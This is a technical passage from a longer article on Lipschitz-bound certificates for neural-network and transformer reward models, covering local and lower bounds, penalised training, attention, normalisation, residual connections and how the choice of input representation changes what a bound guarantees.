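Developers who only need a guarantee near a particular answer can use the biases to find neurons that stay off there, and leave them out of the bound. Huang and colleagues do this in *Training certifiably robust neural networks with efficient local Lipschitz bounds* (2021). Their method takes the weights, one input and a radius, and computes, for each neuron, an interval containing every value its ReLU can receive within that radius of the input. If the whole interval is negative, the ReLU always outputs 0 there, so the method deletes that neuron's row from one weight matrix and its column from the next before computing the spectral norms. Deleting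 rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never looser than the product bound.

Suppose an answer given to the small grader lies at (2, −1) and the radius is 0.5. Throughout the ball, x₂ is at most −0.5, so the second neuron is off and only 0.5·ReLU(3x₁) remains. The local bound is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is exact. Dividing a score gap of 1 by 1.5 gives a distance of 0.67, but the local bound holds only within the radius, so the certified distance is 0.5. This is about three times the 0.16 certified by the global product bound. If the radius exceeds 1, the second neuron may switch on, and the bound returns to 6.18.

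The norms depend on which neurons the method deletes, so it has to recompute them for each input. Huang and colleagues used the method on image classifiers up to the scale of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

Intervals also help with smooth activations, even though few neurons are then exactly constant. The slope of tanh can be anything up to 1 in general, but for inputs between 1 and 2 it stays between 0.07 and 0.42. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), by Xu and Sivaranjani, applies this idea to a semidefinite method that works through the network layer by layer instead of solving one large program. It first bounds each neuron's input within the region, then uses those bounds to narrow the limits on the slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower limits never make the resulting bound worse.

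The benefit of a local bound depends on the radius. Kuang and colleagues, including Xu and Sivaranjani, compare their own results with the local bounds that *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports for an MNIST classifier. At a radius of 1/256, those bounds are similar to a global bound of 5.69 that Kuang and colleagues obtained for a network of their own. At a radius of 1/2, they are about ten times as large.

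*Efficiently computing local Lipschitz constants of neural networks via bound propagation* (Shi et al., 2022) bounds the gradient itself and measures a change to the input by the largest change in any coordinate. The gradient of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices and the slopes of the neurons between them. If each coordinate stays within 0.5 of the answer (2, 0.2), the first neuron of the small grader is on and the second may be on or off, so the first component of the gradient is 1.5 and the second is between 0 and 2. When input changes are measured this way, the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the components' absolute values, which is 3.5 here, compared with a product bound of 7.5.

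In deeper networks, plain intervals lose information because they ignore connections between quantities. If one path through the network contributes 5s to the gradient and another contributes −5s, where s is the unknown slope of the same neuron, the two cancel. Interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and returns a range from −5 to 5. Shi and colleagues instead carry linear upper and lower limits through the calculation, which preserves some of these connections. They can tighten the result further by splitting a case into one where an undecided neuron is on and one where it is off. Each split adds computation, and splitting on every neuron would again require an exponential number of cases. Their bounds were comparable to those of exact methods on very small networks, and they reported tighter results than earlier approximate methods on networks too large for exact computation.

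Local methods need tight intervals for the neurons, but computing the tightest ones is itself intractable, as Kuang and colleagues point out. Practical methods therefore use wider intervals. These usually widen further from layer to layer, which leaves more neurons undecided in the later layers and moves the local bound closer to the global one.

### Lower bounds and measured gaps

The largest gradient length over a sample of inputs is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, so comparing it with the product bound shows how loose the product bound could be. If the largest sampled gradient has length 20 and the product bound is 100, the product bound is at most five times too large.

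*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) measured this gap for image classifiers and a small artificial example. In the artificial example, a ReLU network with two inputs was trained on three overlapping classes until it classified all the training points correctly. The gradients at the training points gave a lower bound of 135.8 on the Lipschitz constant, and sampling a million points from the whole input square raised this to 144.2. The product bound was 389.1, at most 2.7 times the true constant. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and training points lay near these boundaries too, so their gradients came close to the maximum.

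For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. A reward model with such a gap would have no usable certificate. If the true constant allowed an input change of 1 before two answers could swap ranks, the bound would allow a change of only 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1.

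They argue that the constant relevant to realistic inputs is close to the lower bound. To test this on ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients into a million new inputs. The gradients became steeper, but by less than a factor of two. On smaller data sets, adversarial examples and inputs from outside the training distribution raised the lower bound only slightly.

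This is good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but much weaker evidence about the global constant, because blends of photographs cover a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Khromov and Singh therefore define an "effective" constant, restricted to the data distribution and its surroundings. A developer who relies on this constant has to know which inputs the grader will receive.

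Sampling gradients takes much less computation for a reward model than for a large classifier, because a reward model has only one output and a single backward pass gives its whole gradient at an input. ResNet50 has a gradient matrix of 1,000 by 150,528 entries for each ImageNet photograph. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing this matrix for the whole training set would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used a sample of 200,000 images.

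A loose bound might still be useful for comparing networks if it rose and fell with the true constant. Khromov and Singh's measurements give only partial evidence that the product bound does. When they trained a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the product bound grew by a factor of 66, close to the factor of 63 for the lower bound, which is based on measured steepness. With 65,536 neurons per hidden layer, the product bound grew by a factor of only 10, while the lower bound grew by a factor of 40.

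### Training a network to have a tight bound

Kuang and colleagues take a different approach to the problem. Instead of developing a better method for arbitrary networks, they train networks for which the simple product bound is nearly exact. They minimise

ordinary training loss + λ · ‖W_k‖₂ · … · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the largest singular value of each matrix affects the penalty, so training can raise the smaller ones for free. In the penalised networks, the singular values did crowd together near the largest, which makes the matrices better conditioned.

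They also replace ReLU with pairs of activations whose slopes are never both 0. One option is to return both max(0, t) and max(0, −t), one of which has slope 1 or −1 except at t = 0. Their preferred choice returns both cos(t) and sin(t). The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, and trigonometric identities let one absorb the bias into the output weights. For a network with one hidden layer of this kind, they prove that the product bound is too large by a factor of less than √2 times the condition number of the first weight matrix. The proof requires this matrix to have full rank, because otherwise two hidden neurons with identical input weights could cancel, as in sin(x) − sin(x).

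To measure tightness, Kuang and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs that maximised the ratio of output difference to input distance, and used the largest ratio from twenty searches as the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They used cosine and sine activations and set λ to 0.01 for the penalised networks.

| Data set | Penalty | Product bound | Lower bound | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
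| Iris | none | 179.21 | 105.74 | 1.69 | 93.3% |
| Iris | on | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.00 | 96.7% |
| MNIST | none | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 | 98.30% |
| MNIST | on | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 98.59% |

The true constant lies between the two bounds, so the product bound for the penalised MNIST network is at most 10% too large. The penalty reduced the true constant by at least a factor of ten, from above 58.99 to below 5.69. The gain in accuracy on Iris is one more correctly classified flower in a test set of 30.

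The penalty also improved the certificates, which merely scaling down the outputs would not do. At a distance of 0.5, the network trained without the penalty received no certificates, while the penalised network correctly classified 68.4% of the test images with a certificate. An adversarial attack at this distance raised the error rate to 13.04% without the penalty and to 4.90% with it.

The penalty seems to matter more than the choice of activation. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the penalty on MNIST reached a ratio of 1.08, slightly better than the 1.10 for cosine and sine, and the absolute value reached 1.02. However, ReLU had the largest product bound of the five activations tested, at 6.37, and the lowest accuracy, at 98.25%, so it makes less efficient use of the steepness the bound allows. The form of the penalty also matters. When Kuang and colleagues penalised the sum of the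 spectral norms instead of their product, the bound was 11.19 and the ratio 1.22. Penalising the squared entries of the matrices gave a bound of about 36, twice the lower bound.

Other distances gave weaker results. When Kuang and colleagues measured distance by the largest change in any coordinate and used the absolute value as the activation, the penalty reduced the product bound from about 20,600 to 152, but the lower bound was only 45. Part of the remaining factor of 3.4 may arise because the search for a lower bound can miss steep places.

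The MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, which makes them far smaller than any language model. The proof that the bound is nearly tight covers only networks with one hidden layer, so the evidence for deeper networks is experimental. The method also has to be applied during training, so the owner of a reward model trained without the penalty has to retrain it or use methods of analysis that need more computation.

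## Bounds for transformer graders

Developers usually build reward models from transformer language models. The product bound doesn't apply to these models because it requires a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer, and standard attention layers don't have one. Limiting the size of the vectors that enter each attention layer makes a finite bound possible, but the bound for a whole transformer is usually extremely large.

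### Dot-product attention

An attention layer combines information from different tokens. It receives one vector for each of n tokens, x₁ to x_n, and multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_i = Qx_i, a key k_i = Kx_i and a value v_i = Vx_i. The weight of token j in the output for token i is

P_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √m) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √m),

where m is the number of coordinates in a query. This is the softmax function, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σ_j P_ij v_j.

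Transformers run several such calculations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs with another matrix. Language models that generate text also apply a mask, which restricts the average for token i to tokens 1 to i. Only the hidden state at the last token can then depend on the whole input, so the reward head computes the score from that state.

### Why attention has no global constant

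An attention layer becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow because the weights P_ij that multiply the inputs depend on products of those inputs, whereas the weights in a linear layer are fixed.

Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show this. Let Q, K and V all equal 1, and let the tokens be 0, s and −s. The first token's query is 0, so all three weights are 1/3 and the output for that token is the mean, 0. The slope of this output with respect to the first token is (1 + 2s²)/3:

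| s | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

With s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 shifts almost all the weight to the token at 100, so the output rises from 0 to nearly 100. Increasing s makes the slope arbitrarily steep, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. When one token is at zero, the slope grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit. The result holds for distances measured by Euclidean length, by the largest change in any coordinate, or by the sum of the absolute changes. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not make the slope bounded.

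Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement for dot-product attention that does have a global Lipschitz constant. It computes the weights from the squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix for both. For Euclidean distance, its bound grows roughly like √n · log n. They compared the two kinds of attention on a small character-level language model trained with a fixed learning rate. Dot-product attention reached its best test loss, 1.017, with 8 layers, and the replacement reached its best, 1.008, with 12. With 2 layers, the replacement had a higher loss than dot-product attention, 1.168 compared with 1.061.

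Replacing dot-product attention is therefore workable at small scale, but it requires training a new model. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) states that dot-product attention remains the default in large production models. For an existing reward model, the remaining option is to limit the inputs.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Like the function t², attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give a bound for the case where every token vector has Euclidean length at most R. For one head of masked attention it is

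√3 · ‖V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² R⁴ (n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√m.

For attention without a mask, 4n + 1 replaces n + 1. With several heads, one multiplies each head's bound by the norm of its output matrix and adds the results. If ‖V‖₂ and ‖A‖₂ are both 1, the masked bound gives:

| Maximum token length R | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 155 |
| 10 | 5,480 | 10,960 |

For any R, the bound grows about as the square root of the number of tokens, n, and for large R it also grows as R². The square root arises because many tokens can put most of their attention weight on the same token. If all n outputs copy one token's value, moving that value by 1 moves every output by 1, so the combined change has Euclidean length √n.

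A reward model's score depends on the last attention layer's output only at the last token. For a single output, the formula for the slope gives a bound of ‖V‖₂(1 + 2‖A‖₂R²), which does not contain n. This lowers the bound by a factor of about √n for the last layer but not for earlier ones, whose outputs at every token can affect the score.

Castin and colleagues show that the constant does grow with √n in the worst case. For unmasked attention with V equal to the identity, they prove that it is at least √(n − 1)/2, provided that n is not extremely large compared with the other parameters. BERT and GPT-2 meet this condition at any practical text length. At inputs whose tokens are all identical, however, the slope is 1 for every n.

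They split *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into passages of 2 to 100 tokens and measured the steepest slope of individual attention layers at each passage. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens n, so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the slope. In the worst case, the slope grows with √n and would be four times as large. It did grow with √n on artificial inputs designed to be steep. In the trained GPT-2, the slope sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors. Passages of 100 tokens are short compared with most prompts and answers, so these growth rates may not hold for the inputs of a reward model.

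There is also a bound that does not depend on n, but it is usually far worse. It contains the factor exp(2‖A‖₂R²), which is about 10⁸⁷ when ‖A‖₂R² is 100.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs hardly matters in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. This is correct for text of limited length, since a vocabulary contains finitely many tokens, but it only shows that some finite Lipschitz constant exists. Kim and colleagues point out that the constant can still be too large to be useful. They add that each attention layer receives inputs from a different region, which depends on the weights of all earlier layers. A bound for the whole transformer therefore needs a limit on R at every layer.

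### Bounds from the attention weights

The bounds above use only the norms of the weight matrices and the sizes of the inputs. Yudin and colleagues obtain a more specific bound by also using the attention weights P that the layer computes for a given input X, the matrix whose rows are the token vectors. The slope of one head at X is at most

‖V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2‖X‖₂² · ‖A‖₂ · s),

where s measures how strongly the softmax weights respond to small changes. For each token, let p₁ be the largest attention weight and p₂ the second largest. The response is then at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), and s is the largest response among all the tokens.

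| Attention weights of a token | Bound on the response |
|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 on two tokens | 0.039 |
| 0.5 each on two tokens | 0.5 |
| Equal on 100 tokens | 0.01 |

Attention is most sensitive when a token divides its weight evenly between two others. Because s is a maximum, one such token is enough to raise it to 0.5. Concentrating every token's attention makes s small, but it can increase ‖P‖₂, which rises from 1 when all weights are equal to √n when every token gives all its weight to the same one.

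In the worst case, this bound grows in proportion to n, faster than the one from Castin and colleagues, but it can be tighter for actual inputs. Yudin and colleagues tested it on ViT-L, an image classifier that divides each picture into 196 patches and treats them as tokens. Across 5,000 photographs, it was tighter than the earlier bounds they tested. Their estimate of the softmax response was 3.5% too high on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula.

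They found the same ordering on the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a larger model, with 1,500 tokens per image. They did not calculate the true slopes for this model because doing so would have taken too much computation, so the comparison shows which bound is tighter but not how close it is to them. They made no measurements on text.

Computing this bound requires the weight matrices and also P, and one obtains P by running the model on a particular answer. The bound then applies only to the slope at that answer. To certify a ball around the answer, one must also bound how far each layer's attention weights and inputs can vary within the ball.

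### Normalisation layers

In most transformers, a normalisation layer rescales each token vector before it enters attention. RMSNorm, a common version, computes

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x√d / ‖x‖,

where d is the number of coordinates and γ is a learned vector that multiplies each coordinate separately. If every entry of γ is 1, the output always has length √d. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned bias at the end. In both cases the parameters of the normalisation layer limit the length of its outputs, as Castin and colleagues note, so they supply the R that the attention bound needs.

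R can be large. With 4,096 coordinates and γ equal to 1, R is 64, so R² contributes a factor of 4,096. Rescaling the inputs to length 1 and multiplying the query, key and value matrices by 64 only moves the factor from R to the norms of the matrices.

The drawback of normalisation is that its slope grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Two short vectors that point in opposite directions can be very close together, yet RMSNorm sends them to points 2√d apart. Its slope at x is √d/‖x‖ in directions perpendicular to x. With d = 4,096 coordinates, the slope is 1 for a vector of length 64 and 100 for one of length 0.64.

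Implementations usually add a small number ε inside the square root that computes the size of x, which prevents division by zero and limits the slope to 1/√ε, or 1,000 if ε is 10⁻⁶. Normalisation then has a global Lipschitz constant, but a global bound must include a factor of 1,000 for each normalisation layer, even if no real input produces a hidden state near zero. A proof that hidden states never get that close to zero would remove most of this factor. For vectors of length at least 32, the constant in the example is at most 2.

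Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, found that LipsFormer, a transformer designed to have a finite Lipschitz constant, may have no finite bound as implemented. Its theoretical bound contains 1/√ε, but its official code sets ε to 0.

### Residual connections

A transformer layer usually contains two residual connections x + f(x), one around attention and one around a small feed-forward network. Each connection doubles the bound if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the doubling is exact when f returns its input unchanged. Over 24 layers, the doublings multiply the bound by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

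Newhouse and colleagues avoid this doubling by using a weighted average, an idea they take from earlier work. With N residual connections in the transformer, each one returns

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x).

If f has constant 1, so does the average, and the bound for the whole transformer no longer grows with depth. If f has a larger constant, the bound still grows, but more slowly than with ordinary connections. For 24 connections:

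| Lipschitz constant of each f | Bound with x + f(x) | Bound with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 2,086 |
| 100 | 10⁴⁸ | 10¹⁷ |

The average helps greatly as long as the blocks' Lipschitz constants stay close to 1. Keeping them close to 1 is hard because an attention block's constant depends on the size of its inputs.

### Computing a bound for a whole transformer

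Newhouse and colleagues combine these parts into an algorithm that needs only the norms of the weight matrices. It applies to a transformer that has no normalisation layers, uses the averaged residual connections, and divides the dot products in attention by m instead of the standard √m. Dividing by √m suits random queries and keys, but when a query and a key point in the same direction, their dot product can be √m times larger.

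The algorithm measures a token vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by √d. The distance between two inputs is the largest RMS change in any token. Changing one token by 0.1 and changing every token by 0.1 therefore both give a distance of 0.1. In this norm, a weighted average of tokens can't change more than the token that changes most, so the factor of √n does not appear.

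The first stage bounds the size of the activations, the vectors that pass through the network. The token embeddings start with an RMS of at most 1. An attention block can multiply the RMS by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices, because averaging the values does not make them larger. The feed-forward network can multiply it by at most the product of its two matrix norms, divided by 1.13. (The division arises because the network uses GELU scaled down by its steepest slope, 1.13.) If the RMS before a residual connection is at most B and the block can multiply it by at most c, the RMS afterwards is at most

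(1 − 1/N) · B + (1/N) · cB.

Repeating this for every connection gives a limit on the activations at each layer.

The second stage bounds the sensitivity. For the attention calculation itself, Newhouse and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound of

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS values that the first stage allows for queries, keys and values. If all of these are at most 1, the bound is 1. If they can reach 100, it is 10,000. Multiplying by the norms of the surrounding matrices and a fixed factor of 1/3 gives the bound for the attention block.

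For the feed-forward block, the bound is the product of the two matrix norms, since the scaled GELU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Newhouse and colleagues divide this product by 1.13 a second time, which is correct for bounding the size of the activations but not their sensitivity to the input. In a model with 12 such blocks, removing the second division would raise the final bound by a factor of at most about 4.

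Let L be the bound up to a residual connection. If the block's own bound is L_block, the bound afterwards is

(1 − 1/N) · L + (1/N) · L · L_block.

The value after the last layer is the transformer's Lipschitz bound. It limits how much the model's scores for possible next tokens can change relative to a change in the token embeddings.

### Results for trained transformers

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while keeping the norm of each weight matrix near or below a chosen cap. The small models had about 2 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One small model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline, although they warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

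The larger transformers had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. The baseline was a well-tuned transformer of the same kind with normalisation layers and no finite Lipschitz bound. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives its largest single activation value.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
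|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, with ε = 10⁻⁶ | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

A bound of 10 would be useful for a grader because, with a score gap of 1, it would certify that the ranking of two answers stays the same under any change to one answer that moves every token's embedding by less than 0.1 in RMS. But the model with this bound predicts text much less accurately than the baseline. The model that matches the baseline has a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would certify a distance of only 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic (about 10⁻⁴⁵). This model also needed four times as much training text as the baseline to reach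 the same loss.

Even the bound of 10 is strict only if the norms stay within the cap. The method that enforced the cap in this model is approximate, and Newhouse and colleagues report that the actual norms exceeded the cap by around 10%, so a strict bound has to use the actual norms.

### How loose the bound might be

Newhouse and colleagues suspect that 10²⁶⁴ is far above the true constant because the activations stay small. The largest activation they found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, but the first stage of the algorithm allows an RMS of about 10²⁵ after the model's 24 residual connections if every weight norm is at the cap of 16. The attention bound multiplies two such limits, so it includes this overestimate twice at each attention block.

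The overestimated activations explain only part of the bound's size. Replacing the calculated limits with 160 would still give a bound above 10⁷⁰, and that bound would no longer be proven, because other inputs might produce larger activations. The rest comes from multiplying the worst cases of successive blocks, which also makes bounds loose for feed-forward networks. Newhouse and colleagues mention tighter methods such as LipSDP but leave them to future work.

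A transformer with small activations can still be sensitive to changes in its input. The function sin(1000t), for example, stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Estimating the true Lipschitz constant from below would require gradients or a search for pairs of inputs between which the output changes steeply. Newhouse and colleagues report neither for their transformers, and they ran adversarial attacks only on a small image classifier. Their measurements therefore don't determine whether the true constant of the most accurate model is closer to 10 or to 10²⁶⁴.

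Comparing 160 with the baseline's 148,480 does not show which model is more sensitive either. The baseline's normalisation layers shrink large activations before the next block uses them. The slope of RMSNorm is √d/‖x‖, so a change of a given size affects its output less when the input vector is longer.

### From language models to reward models

These transformers are all language models with altered architectures, not reward models. Replacing the output layer with a reward head would be simple, since the head's Lipschitz bound is the length of its weight vector. The architecture is harder to deal with, because a reward model built from a standard language model has normalisation layers, ordinary residual connections and attention scaled by √m, a combination that the algorithm of Newhouse and colleagues doesn't cover.

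One can still roughly estimate what the separate bounds would give for a hypothetical reward model with 32 layers, 4,096 coordinates per token, an input of 1,000 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁶. The model has one attention head per layer, and ‖V‖₂, ‖A‖₂ and every entry of γ equal 1. The normalisation layer sets R to 64, so the masked bound from Castin and colleagues is about 224,000 for each attention layer. The normalisation layer before it contributes a factor of 1,000. Multiplying these factors over 32 layers gives about 10²⁶⁷, excluding the feed-forward blocks.

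Most of these assumptions lower the bound, since real models have many heads and often larger weight norms. Proving that every hidden state has an RMS of at least 1 would remove the factor of 1,000 from each layer, but the bound would still be about 10¹⁷¹.

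## How the choice of input representation changes the guarantee

A Lipschitz bound for a transformer limits how much the score can change when the token embeddings change by a given distance. People and policies, however, edit text, which changes only in whole characters or tokens. Applying the bound to a reworded answer requires knowing how far the rewording moved the embeddings, and that distance is often only weakly related to how much the meaning changed.

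A bound is valid only for the distance used to compute it. The developer chooses both the norm and where to measure the distance, which may be at the raw input, the token embeddings or the output of a whole text encoder.

### Four kinds of input

| Input on which one measures distance | A small change | Can real inputs change that little? | Part of the grader the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels or robot states | A slightly brighter pixel, a joint turned by one degree | Yes, down to the precision of the file or sensor | All of it |
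| One-hot tokens | None, since every swap of one token has length √2 | No | Everything after the tokenizer |
| Token embeddings | A short move of one or more vectors | Only if another token's embedding lies that close | Everything after the embedding table |
| Output of a frozen text encoder | A short move of the one vector that represents the whole text | Sometimes, but it is hard to tell which texts do | Only the layers after the encoder |

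Lipschitz bounds suit images best. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that verifiers treat images as points in a continuous space where every point is a valid image, whereas sentences form a discrete set. Even for images, pixel distance doesn't always match visual similarity. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible, yet it looks the same.

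*Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) divides a reinforcement-learning agent's actions into numerical, ordinal and categorical ones, and the same division fits a grader's inputs. Numerical quantities such as a robot's position have a natural distance, although someone still has to decide how many metres count as much as one radian. For categorical quantities, such as items in a catalogue, distance has no direct interpretation.

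The simplest way to turn categorical tokens into vectors is one-hot encoding, which gives each token its own coordinate and represents it by a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Any two different tokens are then √2 apart in Euclidean distance, so "good" is as far from "fine" as from "bad". Replacing k tokens moves the input by √(2k), so the bound limits how much any k replacements can change the score. The bound also has to hold at points that no text can produce, such as the midpoint between the vectors for "good" and "bad".

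### Three words worked through

Token embeddings do put some words closer together than others. Take the small grader r(x) = 0.5·ReLU(3x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂), whose product bound is 6.18, and suppose that an answer consists of a single word:

| Word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0.2, 1) | 2.30 |
| fine | (0.2, 0.9) | 2.10 |
| bad | (0.3, 0) | 0.45 |

Multiplying the distance between two embeddings by 6.18 gives the largest change in score that the bound allows:

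| Replacement | Distance | Change allowed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| good to fine | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| good to bad | 1.005 | 6.2 | 1.85 |

The highest and lowest of the three scores differ by 1.85, so a limit of 6.2 exceeds the range of scores and is uninformative. A better method of computing the bound would not help. The embeddings of "good" and "bad" are so far apart that even the grader's true Lipschitz constant of 2.5 allows the score to change by 2.51 between them.

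The bound can be useful for short distances. "Good" scores 1.85 higher than "bad", so moving the embedding of one answer by less than 1.85/6.18 ≈ 0.30 cannot reverse their order. "Fine" is only 0.1 from "good", so replacing "good" with "fine" is guaranteed to leave the answer ahead of "bad". "Good" scores only 0.2 higher than "fine", so the bound guarantees their order only for changes shorter than 0.032. No other word is that close to either of them, so this guarantee covers infinitely many vectors but no embedding of a different word.

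One-hot inputs give a weaker guarantee. The embedding table becomes the first layer of the grader, with a spectral norm of 1.38, which raises the product bound to 8.51. Any two distinct one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so the bound allows the score to change by up to 12.0 for every replacement, including "good" to "fine".

### Rescaling the embeddings

Multiply all the embeddings by a positive number c and divide the first weight matrix by c. The first layer receives cx in place of x and computes

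(W/c)(cx) = Wx,

so every score stays the same, while L falls by a factor of c. With c = 100, the small grader has a bound of 0.062 and is exactly as sensitive to a change of word as before. The distance from "good" to "fine" is now 10, and the change allowed is still 0.62.

A Lipschitz bound in embedding space is therefore meaningless until one multiplies it by the distance between the embeddings of actual inputs. Comparisons between reward models need the same correction. A model with a bound of 500 may still be steadier than one with a bound of 5, because its embeddings may lie a thousand times closer together. In a transformer with normalisation layers, rescaling the embeddings by c without changing the scores also requires multiplying the output of every attention and feed-forward block by c. This keeps the block outputs in proportion to the embeddings, and the normalisation layers then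 remove the factor, apart from a small effect of ε.

Stretching the coordinates unevenly can also change the product of L and the distance. In the small grader, we can multiply only the first coordinate of each embedding by 3 and divide the first layer's weights on that coordinate by 3. The scores again stay the same, but the first layer now has norm 1 and the product bound is 2.06. The limit on the score change from "good" to "fine" drops from 0.62 to 0.21, close to the actual change of 0.2, and the limit from "good" to "bad" drops from 6.2 to 2.15. Both sets of limits are valid, so we can use the smaller. A poor choice of coordinates can make a bound loose at the first layer, before the deeper layers have any effect.

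### Bounds that start after a frozen encoder

Developers sometimes keep an existing text encoder fixed and train only a small network on its output. Such a network may have few layers and no attention, which makes a bound easy to compute. If e(x) is the encoder's output for the text x and L is the bound for the small network, then

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖.

The bound does not account for how far the encoder's output, e(x), moves when the text changes. If changing one character can move e(x) by 5 and the Lipschitz constant L is 2, the score may change by up to 10. A developer who reports only L leaves out the encoder, which makes up most of the grader.

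Experiments with CLIP show how much the choice of input representation can matter. CLIP is a pair of networks that embeds images and captions in a shared space. It scores two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product after each is scaled to length 1. Measured on the scaled embeddings, each score has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. But *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on CLIP's text encoder that changed a single character cut accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7% on AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic. With four or more changed characters, accuracy was close to zero.

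They then retrained the text encoder to keep the embedding of an altered caption near the one the original encoder gave the unaltered caption. They left the image encoder unchanged, and accuracy under the one-character attack rose to 60.1%. The Lipschitz constant of the similarity score was 1 before and after retraining, so it could not have shown the improvement.

CLIP's image encoder was even more fragile. Changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 cut accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.4% to 0.0%.

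### Regions of embedding space that contain almost no text

Starting after the encoder raises a further difficulty, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They measured its consequences for two small classifiers that take sentence embeddings reduced to 30 coordinates. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. They drew a region around each embedded sentence and used the verifier ERAN to try to prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout the region. ERAN doesn't use a Lipschitz bound, but a Lipschitz certificate also covers a region of the embedding space, so the same problem arises.

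To check whether the regions contained any text, they generated misspelled and reworded versions of the sentences and counted how many fell inside. The table gives both results for each data set.

| Region around each sentence | Machine questions: regions proven | Machine questions: new versions inside | Medical queries: regions proven | Medical queries: new versions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
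| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around reworded versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The share of regions proven is misleading on its own. It was very high for the smallest cubes, but for the medical queries those cubes contained just 10 of 11,209 new versions. Cubes ten times as wide contained far more text, but ERAN could prove almost nothing about them.

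For the last row, Casadio and colleagues embedded several reworded versions of each sentence, rotated the space to fit the data, and drew the smallest box around each sentence's versions. For the machine questions, these boxes are similar in volume to the wider cubes, yet ERAN proved more of them. Marabou, a more exact verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes for the machine questions and 61.57% for the medical queries. The figures for text inside a region count every region, proven or not, so the share of new versions with a guarantee is smaller than the table suggests.

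### Where embedding distance departs from meaning

Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do. "The water is hot" and "the water is cold" fit into many of the same conversations. Some attacks on text models replace tokens only with others that have similar embeddings, to try to preserve the meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the meaning often changes anyway, and cite one set of attacks in which it changed 56.5% of the time.

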